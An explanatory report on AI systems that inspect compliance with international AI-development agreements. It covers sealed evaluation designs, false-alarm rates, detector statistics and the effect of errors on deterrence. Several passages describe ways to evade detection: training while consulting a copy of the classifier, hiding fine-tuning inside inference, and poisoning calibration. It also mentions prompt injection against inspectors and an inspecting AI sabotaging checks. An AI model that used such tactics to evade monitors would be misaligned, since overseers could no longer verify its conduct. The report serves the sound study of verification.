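# False alarms, ambiguous verdicts and dispute resolution when AI inspectors flag violations

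## How an AI inspector would check an agreement and raise a flag

In arms control, verification means the methods one party to an agreement uses to satisfy itself that another party is keeping it. Researchers have proposed agreements that would limit how fast or how far states and companies develop artificial intelligence. Several of these proposals assign part of the verification to AI inspectors, which are AI systems that examine logs, code, models or network records and report whether they fit the rules. Such a system will sometimes report a party that has done nothing wrong. It will often report something that could be either a breach or an equipment fault, and the party it names may be unable to examine how the system reached its answer.

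In a hypothetical case, State A and State B agree that neither will use more than a fixed amount of computation to train an AI model, which is the stage in which the model learns from data. Each state declares its large data centres and lets the other check them. State B declares that one of its sites runs finished models for customers (inference) and does no training beyond small adjustments that the agreement permits. An AI inspector checking a random sample of the site's records finds three large files that the operator had labelled as backup copies of one finished model. Such copies should be identical, but these differ slightly from one another, as successive saves of a model in training do, so the inspector reports a possible undeclared training run. State B's engineers reply that the files come from a permitted adjustment, which their logging software mislabelled.

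In this case, State A is the verifying party and State B is the inspected party, which technical papers usually call the "verifier" and the "prover" respectively. The roles are reversed at State A's own data centres.

No agreement that relies on AI inspectors is in force at the end of 2026, though interest in one has grown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a July statement in which those employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Some of these tools exist as pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the hardware firm's own trial system, a rack of NVIDIA chips with monitored network links, and a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment. Diplomacy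 is further behind. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but this does not limit AI development.

### Why a machine would do the inspecting

Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives scale and confidentiality as its two reasons for keeping people out of routine inspection. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day even if it samples sparsely. The paper's reference fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests daily.

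The paper's own statistics make this first reason look weaker. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and the verifying party checks *n* records at random, the chance of finding at least one bad record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which does not depend on the size of the fleet. Three hundred checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation if 1 per cent of records break the rules, and three thousand have the same chance if 0.1 per cent do. A few dozen analysts could read three thousand records in a day. Using people becomes impractical when there are many sites to cover or when the agreement has to exclude much rarer violations. Ruling out a rate above about three requests in 100,000, for example, takes some 108,000 checks a day. The formula also assumes that inspectors never miss a violation in a record they check, which neither people nor machines can guarantee.

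Confidentiality is the stronger reason to use an AI inspector. The records hold customers' conversations, proprietary code and sometimes the model itself, and an analyst from a rival state would remember what they read. A computer in a sealed room can read everything and send out only one line. Cankaya considers even a leak of a few bits from that room potentially serious.

### From the network cable to the disclosure

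The design assumes that State B and all its companies may be cheating together, and that State A may be using the inspection to steal State B's secrets. Neither state will trust a complex chip that the other supplied. Cankaya therefore separates capturing evidence from evaluating it, and keeps the capturing device as simple as possible.

That device is a network tap, which copies the traffic passing through a cable. Engineers would group the machines into units whose only outside connections are tapped, so that all prompts, answers and files cross a tapped link. Units used for inference might have a few hundred chips each. The tap divides the copied stream into groups of packets and, without interpreting them, computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the original. Only the hashes leave the building, on a fibre that splits so that both states receive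 the same ones. State B recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing else.

Each hash is a commitment. It reveals nothing about the content to State A, but it binds State B to that content, because a doctored record would no longer match the hash. State B stores the originals and can add a manifest, which lists its claims about what each stretch of hashes contains, such as an answer to a prompt or a file download. The label "backup copy" in the opening case is one such claim, and nobody has checked it at this stage.

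For as long as State B keeps the records, State A can pick hashes at random and demand the originals behind them. It can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat has to evade future tools as well as current ones.

The originals go into a secure evaluation environment inside State B's own data centre, so State A still does not receive them. The environment consists of at least three small computer clusters, whose only connections to outside networks are closely controlled links. State A trusts one cluster, State B trusts another and a third party trusts a third. All the clusters receive the same inputs. Each one checks that the originals match the hashes, reassembles the files, compares them with the manifest and reruns the claimed computation to see whether it gives the recorded output. Inspection software then checks whether the reconstructed workload breaks the rules. The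 clusters compare their results, and nothing leaves the environment until the results match.

The inspection releases only a disclosure, in a format that both states fixed beforehand. If the software finds no problem, the disclosure may contain only the hashes that State A asked about. If it finds one, the disclosure can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. In the opening case, State A would learn that certain stretches of traffic it cannot read look like an undeclared training run.

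A check can also fail before any screening takes place. If State B cannot produce an original that matches its hash, it fails the challenge outright. A rerun that gives a different output is harder to interpret, since State B may have misdescribed the workload or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with one another, no disclosure is released. Cankaya calls for an investigation after a failed rerun or a disagreement, but treats what the investigation would involve as out of scope because the question is partly political. Cankaya also asks the parties to agree in advance on a procedure for telling error from malice, but does not supply one.

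The architecture suits inference better than training, which matters if an agreement limits training runs. The internal networks connecting the chips in a large run carry far more traffic than the link to the outside. To monitor such a run, engineers would have to either enlarge the sealed unit, possibly to cover the whole cluster, or also tap the internal networks and sample their traffic. Cankaya presents the whole system as a working draft and invites specialists to find its mistakes.

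### What the inspector judges

Ordinary software can do some screening that needs no judgement, such as checking whether a deployed model is on a list of approved models. Cankaya's section on inspector agents covers questions that do need judgement, such as whether a model's outputs amount to a forbidden use, or whether a new model belongs on the approved list. The three files in the opening case also need judgement. Filters that look for keywords or simple patterns can fail in these cases, especially when someone is trying to evade them, so Cankaya proposes language models that read the evidence in context.

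The working paper gives early examples of AI inspectors but does not prescribe one. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector around Anthropic's model Claude. It reads hardware measurements such as power draw, memory use and temperature, then judges whether the machines were training or running a model and how large the model was. It reports its answer with a confidence level and the signals it relied on. Anthropic's Clio analyses how customers use Claude and passes only high-level summaries to staff. Anthropic deliberately did not connect Clio to automatic enforcement, even though it was examining its own service and had no hostile state to persuade.

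Cankaya asks for a sufficient chance of detection and a low rate of false positives but does not quantify either. The paper also leaves open whether inspectors can withstand deliberate deception. One known weakness is prompt injection, in which the inspected party hides instructions in the material and the model follows them instead of assessing them.

### Inspection inside companies, and of their code

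Much of this machinery exists to protect secrets. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China could do without it. The paper proposes whole-lab inspection, in which each country would place human inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, with physical access to the sites and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. The inspectors could direct AI systems, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, to read this material and flag possible violations for further review. An inspector who doubted the three files could open them, look up who created them and question that person the same afternoon.

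The drawback is that a rival state could see inside the companies. Choussat and Khoja answer that spies and hackers can already take most of what inspectors would see. That may be true of many companies today, but a government could accept that its security is this weak and still refuse to be bound by treaty to grant such access. Using the company's own AI systems has a further drawback, since the inspected party would supply part of the inspector.

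A narrower design applies to research code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways of checking a ban on certain kinds of AI research. One is to require that an AI system screen all code at high-risk organisations, and possibly experiment logs and research documents too. The system might report only a single statement, such as that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm, without revealing proprietary details. People would step in only when a case called for it. For this to work, Scher says, outside inspectors need to know that the right review took place every time it should have, and the reviewing AI has to be competent, hard to trick and not itself working to sabotage the check. Reviewing declared organisations also cannot cover secret data centres, which Scher regards as the hardest problem of all.

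*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype that works in much this way. A language model reads private files and may answer an outsider's questions only with True, False, Unsure or Error. Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, so a limit of forty questions caps the leak at about 80 bits. The reasons for the answers go into an encrypted report that only the owner of the files can open, so in an inspection, the inspected party would know why the system answered as it did, but the verifying party would not.

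Rowstron tested the prototype on the public code of 21 computer science papers. When the questioner had a randomly chosen paper that did not match the code, the system always answered that the code did not implement it. This shows that the method can work on real code, but a mismatched paper is much easier to detect than a deliberately disguised violation. Rowstron also simulated the secure hardware and sent the files to a commercial model outside it. Cankaya thinks the software could transfer to the MIRI design but objects to the hardware, because rival states are unlikely to trust a commercial vendor's secure chip.

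### Flag, finding, accusation, verdict

All these designs end with a machine's output, but much has to happen before anyone rules that State B broke the agreement. Technical papers obscure this by calling the model's answer a "verdict". The opening case has four separate steps, and different people are responsible for each.

The inspector's report of a possible training run is a **flag**, an unreviewed output indicating that something may break a rule. Engineers from both states approved the software in advance and set how much difference between supposed copies should trigger a flag, so no official makes a decision when one is raised.

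A **finding** is a reviewed statement of what was observed, with its uncertainty. Technical reviewers have to write it. In this case, they might report that the files match their hashes and differ from one another as saves from a training run do, but that a permitted adjustment would leave the same trace and they cannot tell from the sample how much computation the work used. Hashes alone are not enough to support this finding, so under the MIRI design State B would first have to disclose more, whereas a resident inspector under whole-lab inspection would already have the necessary access.

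An **accusation** is a party's claim, made to the other party or in public, that the other party broke a rule. State A's government decides whether to make one, and it considers more than the strength of the finding. It may keep quiet about a strong finding to protect another negotiation, or accuse State B on a defector's word when no inspector has flagged anything.

The **verdict** is the decision on whether there was a violation. The agreement might give a joint commission or an outside body the authority to make it. If the agreement gives nobody that authority, State A and State B will each reach their own conclusion and act on it.

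If State B turns out to have made only a permitted adjustment, the flag was a **false alarm**, a flag raised against compliant activity. If State B had been running a forbidden training run and the inspector had passed the files as ordinary backups, that would have been a **missed violation**. If engineers make the inspector more sensitive to small differences between files, it will miss fewer violations but flag more honest operators. How often a flag is right also depends on the **base rate**, the share of checked items that really are violations. Where almost everyone complies, the base rate is close to zero, and false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the inspector is seldom wrong.

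## How many flags would be false

When State A learns that three of State B's files look like saves from a training run, its officials will want to know how likely the flag is to be right. That depends on the base rate as well as on the inspector's error rates, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of violations that the inspector flags, and *f* its false alarm rate, which is the share of compliant items that it flags. The chance that a given flag is right is then

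*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose an AI inspector screens 1,000,000 workloads in a day, 10 of which break the rules. If it catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of compliant workloads, it raises 9 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990). Only about 0.9 per cent of its flags are right, even though it judges 99.9 per cent of compliant workloads correctly.

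Better detection would hardly help, because catching all ten violations would add only one more correct flag, and the day's thousand false ones would remain. Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more, but the rate would have to fall to about nine in a million before half of the flags were correct. Even on a day when nobody cheats, the inspector would raise a thousand false flags.

The base rate is also the only number in the formula that nobody can measure before the inspections, which are meant to find it. If State A's officials believe that one workload in a thousand is a violation, rather than one in 100,000, the formula gives a flag a 47 per cent chance of being right. State B's officials, who think their side complies, will put the chance near zero. The two governments could therefore accept every figure in the inspector's test report and still disagree about how likely a flag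 is to be right.

### What a second check removes

One remedy is to run a second check on every flagged item. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of violations, wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant workloads, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. About 8 of the 9 correct flags would remain, along with only 10 of the 1,000 false ones. That leaves about 18 flags a day, nearly half of them correct, which a small team could investigate. However, the two checks together would miss about two violations in ten, instead of the one missed by the first check alone.

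Nearly all of the gain depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. If the second check repeats half of the first one's mistakes, those 500 false flags remain, along with 5 of the others, for a total of 505. Even if it repeats only one in a hundred, it leaves twice as many false flags as an independent check would.

| Checks applied | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
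|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Independent second check | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Second check repeats 1 in 100 mistakes | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| Second check repeats half of the mistakes | 8 | 505 | 1.6% |

Engineers who tested each check separately would not notice the overlap. The 500 shared mistakes are 0.05 per cent of the day's workloads, so they could already be counted in an overall false alarm rate of 1 per cent. To find them, the engineers would have to run the second check on items the first had wrongly flagged and count how many it cleared.

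### Why inspectors may err together

Running the same software twice is the extreme case. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares an AI agent's recorded actions with written rules, so that users can claim compensation when the agent breaks one. The program always gives the same answer for the same record, so running it again would clear no false alarms. The three computer clusters in the MIRI design have the same limit. Their agreement protects against a faulty or doctored machine, but if all three run the same inspection software, it does not protect against that software's misjudgements.

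Two different language models share less than that, but they may still share a lot. Their developers train them on much of the same public text, sometimes start from the same openly released model, and might tune both inspectors on the same few example violations. A permitted workload unlike any of those examples may look suspicious to both. The two models would also read the same evidence, so in the opening case both would see the wrong label on the files.

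An experiment with much simpler detectors shows that two of them can make all the same false flags on a task. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current drawn by one NVIDIA chip during various kinds of work and ran three classifiers on the recordings. All three were random forests, in which hundreds of decision trees vote on the answer, but they were trained on different recordings. One of the innocent tasks was prefill, when a model reads a prompt before it starts to answer. Two of the classifiers labelled every five-second window of prefill as training, while the third did so for 2.4 per cent of them. A verifying party that used the first two as its first and second checks would have cleared none of these false flags, but pairing either of them with the third would have cleared nearly all. The prefill came from a single run,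 and small classifiers are poor guides to how often two language models would share a mistake. Still, the result suggests that a verifying party cannot assume two inspectors are independent just because they had different training data.

A second check that uses different evidence is more promising. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification that they consider largely independent: security features inside the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect the chip features to eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. A power meter cannot repeat a language model's misreading of a file label, but a permitted workload could still be so unusual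 that it looks wrong both in the logs and on the meter.

### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score and raise a flag when it exceeds a threshold. Engineers choose that threshold to balance missed violations against false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, expect a regulator hunting for covert training to accept more false alarms from the same detector than a cloud company that does not want to bother its customers.

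*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a test that deliberately errs towards false alarms, to catch developers who split a training run into pieces or disguise it as something else. Cloud companies would compare each workload with three limits, on total computation, computation per second and the speed of the links between machines. A workload above all three would count as training, and one above any single limit would count as potential training, which inspectors may investigate. The paper suggests setting the limit on total computation a hundred times below the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run, so that the pieces of a divided run still exceed it. A large weather simulation could also be flagged.

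They accept this because a missed training run might be very dangerous and because so few companies can afford frontier training that the number of unneeded inspections stays manageable. The second reason applies better to a national regulator than to two rival states, because every unneeded inspection between rivals exposes secrets. They report no experiment, so the method has no measured error rate.

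The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, decides in advance what rate of false alarms it will tolerate. Its inspectors compare the amount of material in a plant's records with the amount they measure. Because no measurement is exact, the two amounts will usually differ even if nothing is missing. The agency's safeguards glossary defines the false alarm probability as the chance that statistical analysis indicates missing material when nobody has diverted any. For planning purposes, inspectors usually set this probability at 5 per cent or less.

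That choice determines the threshold. If measurement errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a 5 per cent false alarm probability means investigating any measured shortfall above 1.645σ. If someone has removed 3.29σ of material, the measured shortfall has a 95 per cent chance of exceeding that threshold. If the inspectors want only one false alarm in a thousand, they have to raise the threshold to 3.09σ, and their chance of detecting the same removal drops to 58 per cent. At one false alarm in 100,000, it drops to about 16 per cent.

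A false-alarm rate of five per cent is workable for an agency that examines a limited number of material balances each year. At the same rate, an AI inspector would raise 50,000 false flags per million compliant workloads. Demanding a far lower rate from a single measurement has the drawbacks shown in the figures above, so a verifying party would do better to gather more evidence before raising a flag.

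In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter on a data centre's supply. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, so power rises and falls about once a second. Their software searches for that rhythm, even when it speeds up or slows down. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1 per cent for each five-minute window, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training. A day has 288 such windows, so a compliant data centre would set off nearly three false alarms daily. When they judged a whole day of readings together, they could fix the rate at 0.1 per cent per day, or one false alarm per meter in a little under three years. These rates are for power traces from their own model of a data centre, and they note that other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trip the meter.

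### Error rates measured on AI hardware

Rahman and Tajdari tested a random forest classifier on nine readings that NVIDIA chips report every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models. On runs held out of its training data, the classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. More than 97 per cent of its flags were correct.

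That last figure depends on how common training was in the test set, where it made up 867 of the 1,404 runs. If one workload in 100,000 were a violation, the same classifier and threshold would raise about 3,100 false flags for each correct one. Developers of detectors usually test on balanced collections like this because they need enough examples of both kinds of workload. The detection rate and false alarm rate may carry over to real use, but the share of flags that are correct will not.

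Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a chip with a probe clamped round its power cables, which avoids relying on readings that the operator's software could forge. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data. Numerical precision looks less useful as a signal. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that it can separate training from inference, because developers have also trained large models with low-precision arithmetic.

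Gargiulo and Kulp also added a rule to catch very brief traces of training. Their results show a common problem with testing a rule on the same data used to set it. They chose the lowest threshold at which the rule flagged none of their honest recordings that the classifier had passed, so it was certain to add no false alarms on those recordings. When they set the threshold on part of the recordings and counted errors on the rest, the rule did add some false alarms.

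Kimpson used the same type of probe, but the detector models the operator's declared work and flags anything else, rather than trying to recognise training. The verifying party therefore needs no examples of cheating to build it. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the honest windows in a calibration set would exceed it. On recordings from another day, the false alarm rate was 0.6 per cent while the chip was generating text and 0.1 per cent while it was idle. These rates were below 5 per cent because the idle chip behaved unusually on the calibration day. A drift in the other direction is just as possible and would raise the rate above 5 per cent. Cruder versions of the detector, each built from about four minutes of one run, flagged an average of 29 per cent of the same work on other days. An agreement can fix a false alarm probability in advance, as the IAEA does, but the real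 rate will match it only if the calibration resembles later conditions.

To reduce false alarms, Kimpson's monitor reports a problem only when three of five consecutive windows look wrong. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of it idle time. At that rate per chip, a fleet with a monitor on each of its 200,000 chips, the size of the MIRI paper's reference fleet, would produce more than half a million false alarms a day. An estimate based on a single alarm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a rate a hundred times lower would produce over 5,000 a day.

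The detector also cannot distinguish between kinds of undeclared work. It raised an alarm almost continuously when the chip ran undeclared but ordinary scientific computing, and its scores for that work overlapped with those for training. Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, a departure from expectations that needs investigation but may not be a breach.

Searches for undeclared sites also produce false alarms. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers how a government could find small groups of chips from electricity grid data. Sixteen advanced chips, roughly the most that a draft treaty from MIRI would leave unregistered, use about as much power as twenty American households. They use it day and night, whereas most businesses draw much less power when they close. Parshall looked for constant demand among 796 buildings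 with an average load above 50 kilowatts, and 6 fitted the pattern. At that rate, there would be about 3,700 flags nationwide. In a model of the whole US building stock, only about 7 or 8 of 492,000 buildings of that size fitted the pattern. The lower figure may be closer to the truth because the 796 buildings were not a representative sample, but neither figure is reliable enough yet for planning an inspectorate.

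A careful evader would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or another large electricity user, where this screen cannot isolate them, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need roughly 30,000 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site in a covert network, about as many visits as the US workplace safety agency makes. Nearly all of them would be to innocent businesses.

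### Error rates when software reads the logs

Power readings cannot show whether an AI system broke a rule about how people may use it, so the inspector has to read records, as a program by Hua and colleagues does. The program checks only rules that it can decide from the record, such as a ban on sending money to a particular account. It leaves out rules that need interpretation, which cause disputes of their own. Across three collections of test tasks, it detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one, and its false alarm rate was 6.7 per cent. At that rate, a million compliant workloads would produce 67,000 false flags.

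Many of the missed violations depended on facts that appeared only in ordinary conversation, such as whether a user had given permission. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record such facts as structured data, detection rose to 79.8 per cent, but the false alarm rate also rose slightly, to 7.4 per cent.

### Can a rerun give exactly the same answer?

The MIRI design also reruns recorded work to check that the output is the same. A mismatch is suspicious only if an honest rerun would match, and researchers disagree about whether it would.

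The difficulty comes from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition varies with the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is handling at once. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most probable next word.

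They conclude that a verifying party will usually have to tolerate some difference. In their method, both sides use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The verifying party works out which token (a word or part of one) it would have picked at each point, and scores how far the recorded token falls short of it. More than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. The method averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with scores from honest runs on several kinds of equipment. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1 per cent, it could reliably detect a heavily compressed copy of a model within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

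The false alarm rate in this method depends on which hardware and software count as honest. For one of the three models the researchers tested, a widely used software package deviated from the reference about as much as one of the alterations they wanted to catch. They left that package out of the honest group for their main results, so an operator who used it in good faith could expect flags. Including it would have made some real alterations harder to detect. Even without the package, differences between two types of chip were enough to hide the smallest alterations to this model.

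Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that no tolerance is necessary. Most of the variation is repeatable, because the same setup adds the numbers in the same order every time. If the operator records the type of chip, the exact model, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together, the verifying party can reproduce the output to the last bit. Cankaya found identical results from different physical chips of the same type. The paper also describes a program that imitates four types of NVIDIA chip on an ordinary processor and, in one test, reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly. The exceptions were certain routines for handling compressed models, in which the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

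The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both attribute differing results to the order of addition, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that exact comparison can work on fixed equipment with suitable software. They doubt that real operators, who mix chips and write their own code, will meet those conditions. Cankaya thinks good records are enough. Cankaya's position looks stronger for an agreement between states, because the agreement could require such records, but it covers only inference on NVIDIA chips. Training more often uses routines in which the order of addition is unpredictable, although developers can choose alternatives.

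Exact comparison would eliminate statistical false alarms, but bad records would cause others. Cankaya found that a major update to one software library changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent. If State B's engineers installed such an update and forgot to log it, genuine outputs would fail the comparison until somebody noticed the omission. These false alarms would occur close together and look like a pattern of violations.

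### Detectors against an opponent

The false alarm rates given so far are for honest operators. A verifying party also needs to know how well detection works when the inspected party tries to mislead the detector, because it may have to accept more false alarms to catch disguised training. Researchers have tested some of these methods against such attempts.

| Work | Disguises tested | Detection of the most successful disguise |
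|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 20 families, some designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 4 | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | 5, not adapted to the detector | At least 99.9% of windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 8, in simulation | 27% of five-minute windows; 87% of day-long runs |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 1 simple manipulation | Remained high |

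The other work offers less. Seferis and Fist reason through possible evasions, and Parshall calculates where an evader might hide, but neither tested against an actual evader. Cankaya's experiments concern honest reruns. Hua and colleagues assume that the agent's provider has installed the recording software faithfully and that the agent cannot bypass it, which are strong assumptions to make about a state that may be cheating.

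Rahman and Tajdari ran the most demanding contest. In each of five rounds, they designed new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. In the last round, the evader had access to the classifier's internals. One tactic was to run a copy of the classifier during the work, train only while its estimated probability of training was low, and switch to another task when the estimate rose. The tactics in this round evaded the existing classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise included in its training data, but between 43 and 87 per cent of those the researchers had held back. An inspected party would presumably use a disguise that the classifier had not been trained on.

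The hardest disguise to detect, both for them and for Gargiulo and Kulp, was adjusting only a small part of a model and scattering the adjustments through long stretches of ordinary inference. Kimpson's recordings did not include this disguise, so the near-perfect result in the table is less impressive than it looks. But the disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The one that worked best against the simulated power meter required roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result.

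An operator could also raise the detector's threshold by secretly training while inspectors record the declared work for calibration. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 honest windows used for calibration, the threshold rose and the detector missed every window of one kind of hidden training. It also flagged less of the honest work than before, so a low false alarm rate can mean that someone has tampered with the calibration. Kimpson advises inspectors to run known training on the chip from time to time, as similar as possible to the kind a cheat would hide, to check that the detector still catches it.

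Training a detector on disguised violations can make it raise more false alarms against honest operators. Kimpson ran three classifiers on prefill, and only one passed nearly all of it. Gargiulo and Kulp had trained that version without any disguised examples, and it missed every window of the hidden training that most resembled permitted work. Their other version, trained with disguised examples, caught that training but also flagged all of the prefill.

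## What false alarms do to deterrence

To deter State B, an inspection regime must make cheating a worse bet than complying, but it can do this without catching every violation. Whether it succeeds depends on how often it falsely accuses states that are complying, as well as on how often it catches real violations.

Cankaya argues for the MIRI design mainly on the grounds that it would detect cheating. The design treats State B as a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to go undetected. Inspectors would need to catch State B only once, however often it cheated, so checking a small random sample of records could be enough. In Cankaya's summary, the threat of detection deters cheating when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the expected gain.

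*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced the concept for protocols that let parties who distrust one another compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. Earlier protocols either were secure only if everyone followed the instructions or resisted every possible attack but were very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell wanted something in between, for companies and governments that were willing to cheat but wanted to avoid the embarrassment of being caught. Each of their protocols has a deterrence factor, ε. If a cheating strategy would succeed with probability *p*, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε*p*, so cheating can still work but always carries a known minimum risk of detection.

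The covert-adversary paper excludes false alarms by definition, because the protocol may announce that a party cheated only if it did. The paper uses a coin toss to show why cheating can be hard to prove. Honest tosses give 0 and 1 equally often, and a cheat's tosses give 1 twice as often as 0, but no single toss proves cheating. A flag from an AI inspector is often more like one of these tosses than the proof of cheating that the covert-adversary argument assumes.

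### The inequality with false alarms

Suppose State B gains *G* by cheating and any punishment costs it *L*. Let *d* be the chance that it suffers the punishment if it cheats, and *a* the chance that it suffers the punishment if it complies. Both cover the whole period over which State B is deciding, and both count only flags that survive review and lead to a penalty. On average, cheating is worth *G* − *dL* and complying is worth −*aL*. Complying is at least as good if −*aL* ≥ *G* − *dL*, which rearranges to

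(*d* − *a*)*L* ≥ *G*

If State B would gain 30 by cheating and a cheat has a 50 per cent chance of a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 50. Without false alarms, State B therefore complies. If it also has a 25 per cent chance of being punished when it complies, cheating raises its expected penalty by only 25, from 25 to 50. That is less than the gain of 30, so it cheats. It would also cheat if there were no false alarms but the chance of punishing a cheat fell to 25 per cent. Only the difference between the chance of punishing a cheat (*d*) and the chance of punishing a compliant state (*a*) matters, so a one-point rise in false punishments weakens deterrence as much as a one-point rise in missed violations. If the two chances are equal, cheating does not change State B's chance of punishment, and no penalty, however large, can deter it.

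This is why a flag cannot lead straight to a penalty. If it did, an inspector that raised a thousand false flags a day would bring the chance of punishment close to 1 for every party, guilty or not.

Negotiators might try to make up for false alarms with a harsher penalty. The table gives the penalty they would need in the same example, where the gain is 30 and the chance of punishing a cheat is 50 per cent.

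| Chance of punishing a compliant party | Penalty needed | Average loss to a compliant party |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 0 |
| 10% | 75 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 |
| 30% | 150 | 45 |
| 40% | 300 | 120 |

The penalty rises faster than false alarms do, and honest parties bear much of it. A state that expects to comply and still lose 120 has good reason not to sign.

### Is a false alarm always as bad as a missed violation?

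The inequality is a standard result in the economics of crime. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, trace it from Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, through John Harris's addition of wrongful convictions in 1970, to a 1986 paper by Ivan Png that included both kinds of error. They also tested it in a laboratory experiment in which participants could steal from one another and faced varying risks of wrongful punishment and wrongful acquittal. Both errors increased theft, and wrongful punishment increased it more.

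Risk aversion can explain the difference. An innocent person has no gains from theft to offset the fine, so the same fine hurts them more than it hurts a thief. When Rizzolli and Stanca held the expected utility gain from theft constant, the two errors had the same effect. A government that fears a large loss more than it values an equal gain would behave like the risk-averse thief, so false alarms would do more harm than the inequality implies.

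False alarms may also weaken deterrence less than the older result implies. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, points out that committing a crime does not protect anyone from being convicted of somebody else's. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, defend the older result, but Lando's point matters for AI inspection because State B's ordinary workloads would go on raising false alarms while it cheated elsewhere. If inspectors catch the cheating itself with probability *s*, and at most one penalty applies, a cheating State B escapes punishment only if it avoids both detection and a false alarm. Its chance of punishment is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*), which is *s*(1 − *a*) higher than if it complied. With *s* at 50 per cent and *a* at 25 per cent, the difference is 37.5 points, so a penalty of 100 outweighs the gain of 30 after all.

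The original inequality still holds in this case, but *d* has risen along with *a*. False alarms do their full damage to deterrence only when cheating does not add to the risk of a false alarm, for example when a commission reaches one overall judgement on each state.

*The effect of type-1 error on deterrence* (Lando and Mungan, 2018) extends the criticism to mistakes about whether an act broke the law. Courts try law-abiding people less often than offenders, so a higher error rate in court mostly affects people who are not law-abiding. This is less reassuring when software screens every record, because compliant parties may then come up for review nearly as often as cheats.

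False alarms can also reduce the penalty itself. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* argues that a criminal record carries less stigma when more of the people who have one are innocent. When a state is found in violation, much of the penalty is damage to its reputation, and that damage would shrink in the same way if other governments learned that findings were often wrong. Those governments also need a way to check an accusation. In Aumann and Lindell's model, the honest party detects the cheating but cannot prove it to anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes later protocols that produce a proof any third party can verify. A flag based on a language model's judgement comes with no such proof.

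### Inspection games

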